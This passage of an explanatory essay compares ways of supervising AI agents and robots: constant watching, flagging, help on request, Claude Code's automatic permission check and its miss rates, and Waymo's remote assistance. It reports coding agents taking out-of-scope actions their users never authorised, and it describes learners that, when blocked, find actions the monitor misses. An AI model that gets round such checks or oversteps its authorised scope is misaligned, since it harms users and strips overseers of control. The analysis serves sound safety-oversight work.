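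Help on request takes even less of the supervisor's time. If the learner asks on 1% of its actions, answering takes about 1.4 hours. But if it recognises only 80% of the dangers, it misses ten. Compared with flagging, help on request saves 1.4 hours but allows five more damaging actions, so it is worthwhile only if each does damage equivalent to less than about 17 minutes of labour.

### Whether a person who checks everything catches more

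The 2% miss rate assumed for the watcher is optimistic because it doesn't account for dangers that develop faster than a person can react. In the studies described earlier, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to retake control. If a tenth of the damaging actions happen too fast for the watcher to stop, the miss rate is at least 10%, however attentive the watcher is.

People who approve actions have time to think, but they may stop using it. The 97% approval rate among Claude Code users is only weak evidence of this, because a perfect reviewer in the worked example would approve 99.95%. Anthropic's test with paid professional testers is better evidence. Partway through each tester's session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the testers caught 13.6% of these commands.

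In the worked example, a person with that catch rate would spend 139 hours on approvals and still let 43 of the 50 damaging actions through.

The paired results from the same test also show that people added little to the automatic check. People approved 800 of the 937 commands the check blocked, and they blocked only six that it allowed. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people had been able to overrule the check and had made the same decisions, the combined system would have caught only 13%.

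This result is a warning for any scheme in which a person reviews the actions a program flags. The reviewer can approve safe actions that were flagged by mistake, but can't stop dangerous actions the program missed, and may approve some dangerous ones it flagged. A reviewer who knows a program has flagged an action would presumably look harder than these testers did, but the test didn't measure this.

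The testers had less reason to care than most users because they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. The company that ran the test also sells the automatic check. The fall in the testers' catch rate as sessions went on seems to come from habit, although the people who got through the most prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest. Someone watching a robot near a stairwell has an easier job than someone reading commands, because a robot rolling towards a drop looks dangerous.

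### What is known about tired and inattentive overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing an AI agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. It builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does on its own, the less practice its operator gets and the less ready the operator is when something goes wrong.

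Theirs is a position paper with no new experiment, and the research behind its claims varies in strength:

- The best-supported claims concern automation in general. Earlier studies found that people accept automated suggestions even when they are wrong, and that people who go from doing a task to monitoring it lose track of what is happening.
- Some studies have looked at coding agents directly. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.
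- The claim that overseeing agents causes lasting loss of skill is mostly an inference from other uses of AI. One source found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which Mitchell and colleagues call initial evidence.
- They describe a feedback loop in which tired people approve bad work, and training on those approvals teaches the agent to produce work that tired people approve. They call this loop potential and offer no measurement of it.

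The testers' catch rate fell within a session, which supports the claim about fatigue and habit but doesn't show that anyone became permanently worse at spotting danger.

If a person approves 43 of 50 damaging actions, the Blocker's training data labels those 43 as allowed, and the Blocker learns to allow them too. This feedback loop deserves attention even without direct evidence.

The most useful remedy here from Mitchell and colleagues' list is to plant known errors and see whether the overseer catches them. The room robot's engineers could occasionally replay a recorded approach to the boarded-over stairwell on the supervisor's screen. Counting the replays the supervisor fails to stop would replace the guessed 2% with a measured rate. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts, which don't depend on supervisors noticing their own fatigue.

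### How people supervise coding agents

The largest public record of how people choose to divide their attention comes from coding agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed use of Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026, when users had to approve each action by hand by default. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

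Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent between user messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, but users also have more to interrupt when an agent runs without approvals.

As with the robot arms, the rate of interruptions doesn't measure danger. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing damage was not among the five most common reasons.

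On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. But only 11% of its stops were to request approval before acting, while 35% were to offer the user a choice of approaches. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

Supervisors could save time by approving only irreversible actions. In a sample of about a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, approving only the irreversible actions among 100,000 would take a little over an hour, compared with 139 hours for approving all of them. However, a model classified the actions, and Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand. Some reversible actions also do damage if nobody notices in time to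 reverse them.

Since then, the automatic check has largely replaced manual approval. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started with the check on.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

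### How well the automatic checks work

The check in Claude Code reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops the agent and prompts the user. This is a sensible use of the user's time, because repeated blocks suggest that either the check is wrong or the agent is attempting something it shouldn't do.

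The miss rate of this check varies greatly from test to test. The tests used different versions of the product and defined dangerous actions differently. The table applies each test's miss rate to the 50 damaging actions in the worked example.

| Test | Misses | Damaging actions let through, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial attacks by an outside company, after improvements | 7% | 3 or 4 |
| Dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | 11% | 5 or 6 |
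| Real cases in which the agent overstepped | 17% | 8 or 9 |
| Server and code maintenance, with the limits left unstated | 54% | 27 |

The last row comes from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave three coding agents requests, such as deleting old files, for a range of projects. They counted an action as out of scope if it touched something the user wasn't entitled to change. The checks built into Codex and Qwen Code did worse than Claude Code's, missing 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions respectively. All three also blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions. The difference between their blocking rates for permitted and out-of-scope actions was too small to rule out chance.

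Most of these misses happened because neither the request nor the information the agent had gathered stated the rule that the action broke. This was true of 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating whose files the agent could delete and where, the three checks' miss rates on those 132 actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. False alarms fell too. Using a stronger model as the checker didn't help. It seemed to help in Claude Code's case only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block.

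The agents also improved. When the rule was stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 fresh attempts. The sentences stating the rule came from the answer key, so they were clearer and more complete than what most users would write. Even so, the result strongly supports writing down what counts as damage before paying for a better teacher.

Most of the misses on real cases that Anthropic examined in its own test had a related cause. The check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Someone who asks an agent to clean up some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic describes the check as better than having no approvals but arguably worse than carefully reviewing every action.

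Reading a command doesn't always reveal the damage it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to run a deployment tool that also overwrites a source file. A person or program that reads only the command will probably approve it, because it is exactly what the user requested. The paper's approver relies on a report of what the command does when it runs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. The report showed the source code replaced by a comment, which was reason enough to block the command.

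The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision and cost about two cents per task, which makes it cheaper than a person but not much faster. A coding agent can wait that long, but a robot moving at half a metre per second travels 1.6 metres in that time. Near a stairwell, the robot needs a simpler automatic check, such as a distance sensor wired to the brakes.

### Remote help for driverless cars

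Driverless taxis get help on request. When a car can't interpret something, it sends a question to a remote worker, and its software can accept or reject the answer. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), nobody continuously monitored the company's cars in February 2026, and about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week.

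Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so each hour of duty covered about 340 miles. If the cars averaged 20 miles an hour, each worker covered about 17 moving cars. Chinese companies have reported similar ratios. According to Human Progress, regulators there long required about one remote operator for every three cars, and Pony.ai had reached one for every 20 by early 2025.

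These figures show how many people were available but not how often the cars needed them. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies the office had asked refused to disclose how often remote workers step in. Waymo wrote in its reply, published in the companies' letters to the senator (2026), that answers take seconds on average and that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone replies. Without the number of requests, outsiders can't work out the human time per mile or tell whether the cars are sending fewer as they improve.

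According to the driverless-truck company Aurora, a truck that asks for help and gets no answer should make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway. Help on request is much safer with such a fallback, because a slow teacher then causes a delay instead of a crash.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested this arrangement. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that they can go. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 pm and that answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service about an hour later. Between noon and 11 pm, cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them because of ordinary traffic. In over 96% of these stops, the car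 drove on by itself.

Such a surge can overwhelm staff who are usually not busy. Suppose one teacher looks after 40 robots, each of which asks for help once an hour and needs 30 seconds of attention. The teacher is busy for only 20 minutes an hour, but if a power cut makes all 40 robots ask at once, the last one waits nearly 20 minutes. Engineers who plan for the average number of requests will have too few teachers when something unusual affects every robot at once. Waymo has since added a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that one update can replace many separate answers.

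The teacher can also be wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped near a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The car was right to ask and waited safely for the answer, so the mistake was the remote worker's. The incident also weakens the companies' assurance that their cars reject unsafe advice.

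No US federal standard yet covers how quickly remote workers must respond or how many cars each can serve. In July, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the government was updating its guidance on automated vehicles and had opened a public consultation that includes remote assistance.

### How a learner in training differs

Taxis and coding agents go into service after most of their training, which makes them easier to supervise than the room robot in several ways.

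Waymo's cars attempt damaging actions less often than robots that are still learning, and mostly not to see what happens. A robot that learns by exploring may try the same fatal move hundreds of times. Waymo's ratio of workers to cars is therefore a poor guide to how many new robots one person can supervise.

Waymo's cars can also ask about a dark traffic light because engineers taught them to recognise one. A new learner doesn't start with this knowledge of when to ask. Even after 100 games of practice, the Pac-Man learners reduced how much their teacher had to watch by only 11%.

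A learner also adapts to being stopped. When Claude Code blocks a command, the agent looks for another way to do the task within that session. If a learner in training does this thousands of times and keeps what works, it may find the actions the check misses. By the end of training, the miss rate may then be higher than the one engineers measured at the start, as happened with the first Blocker in Road Runner.

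Stopping is usually a safe fallback for a coding agent, and often for a taxi, but it may not be safe for a learner that has already picked up speed.

### Choosing for the room robot

Suppose replacing the robot would take 200 hours of labour. Early in training, it proposes 50 damaging moves in every 100,000, and with the miss rates of the worked example, flagging lets through four more of these than constant watching does. Flagging therefore saves 19 hours of work but adds an expected 800 hours of replacement labour, so the engineers should pay someone to watch.

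They should also install the sensor that triggers the brakes. In the coding test, people added almost nothing to an automatic check, but there both were judging the same text. At the stairs, the sensor and the supervisor have different strengths. The sensor reacts within a tenth of a second and isn't affected by boredom, while the supervisor knows about the wet floor.

Approving every move would slow the robot down too much to be worthwhile. The engineers can require approval only for the few decisions that change what the robot could damage, such as removing the boards from the stairwell or letting it into a new room.

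As the robot learns, the log should show fewer damaging proposals. Once they fall to one in every 100,000 moves, flagging lets through 0.08 more than watching does, but takes fewer hours overall unless a fall uses up more than about 240 hours. If a fall uses up 200 hours, the supervisor can stop watching and review only what the program flags, as long as the program's miss rate is still 10% when the engineers retest it on staged hazards.
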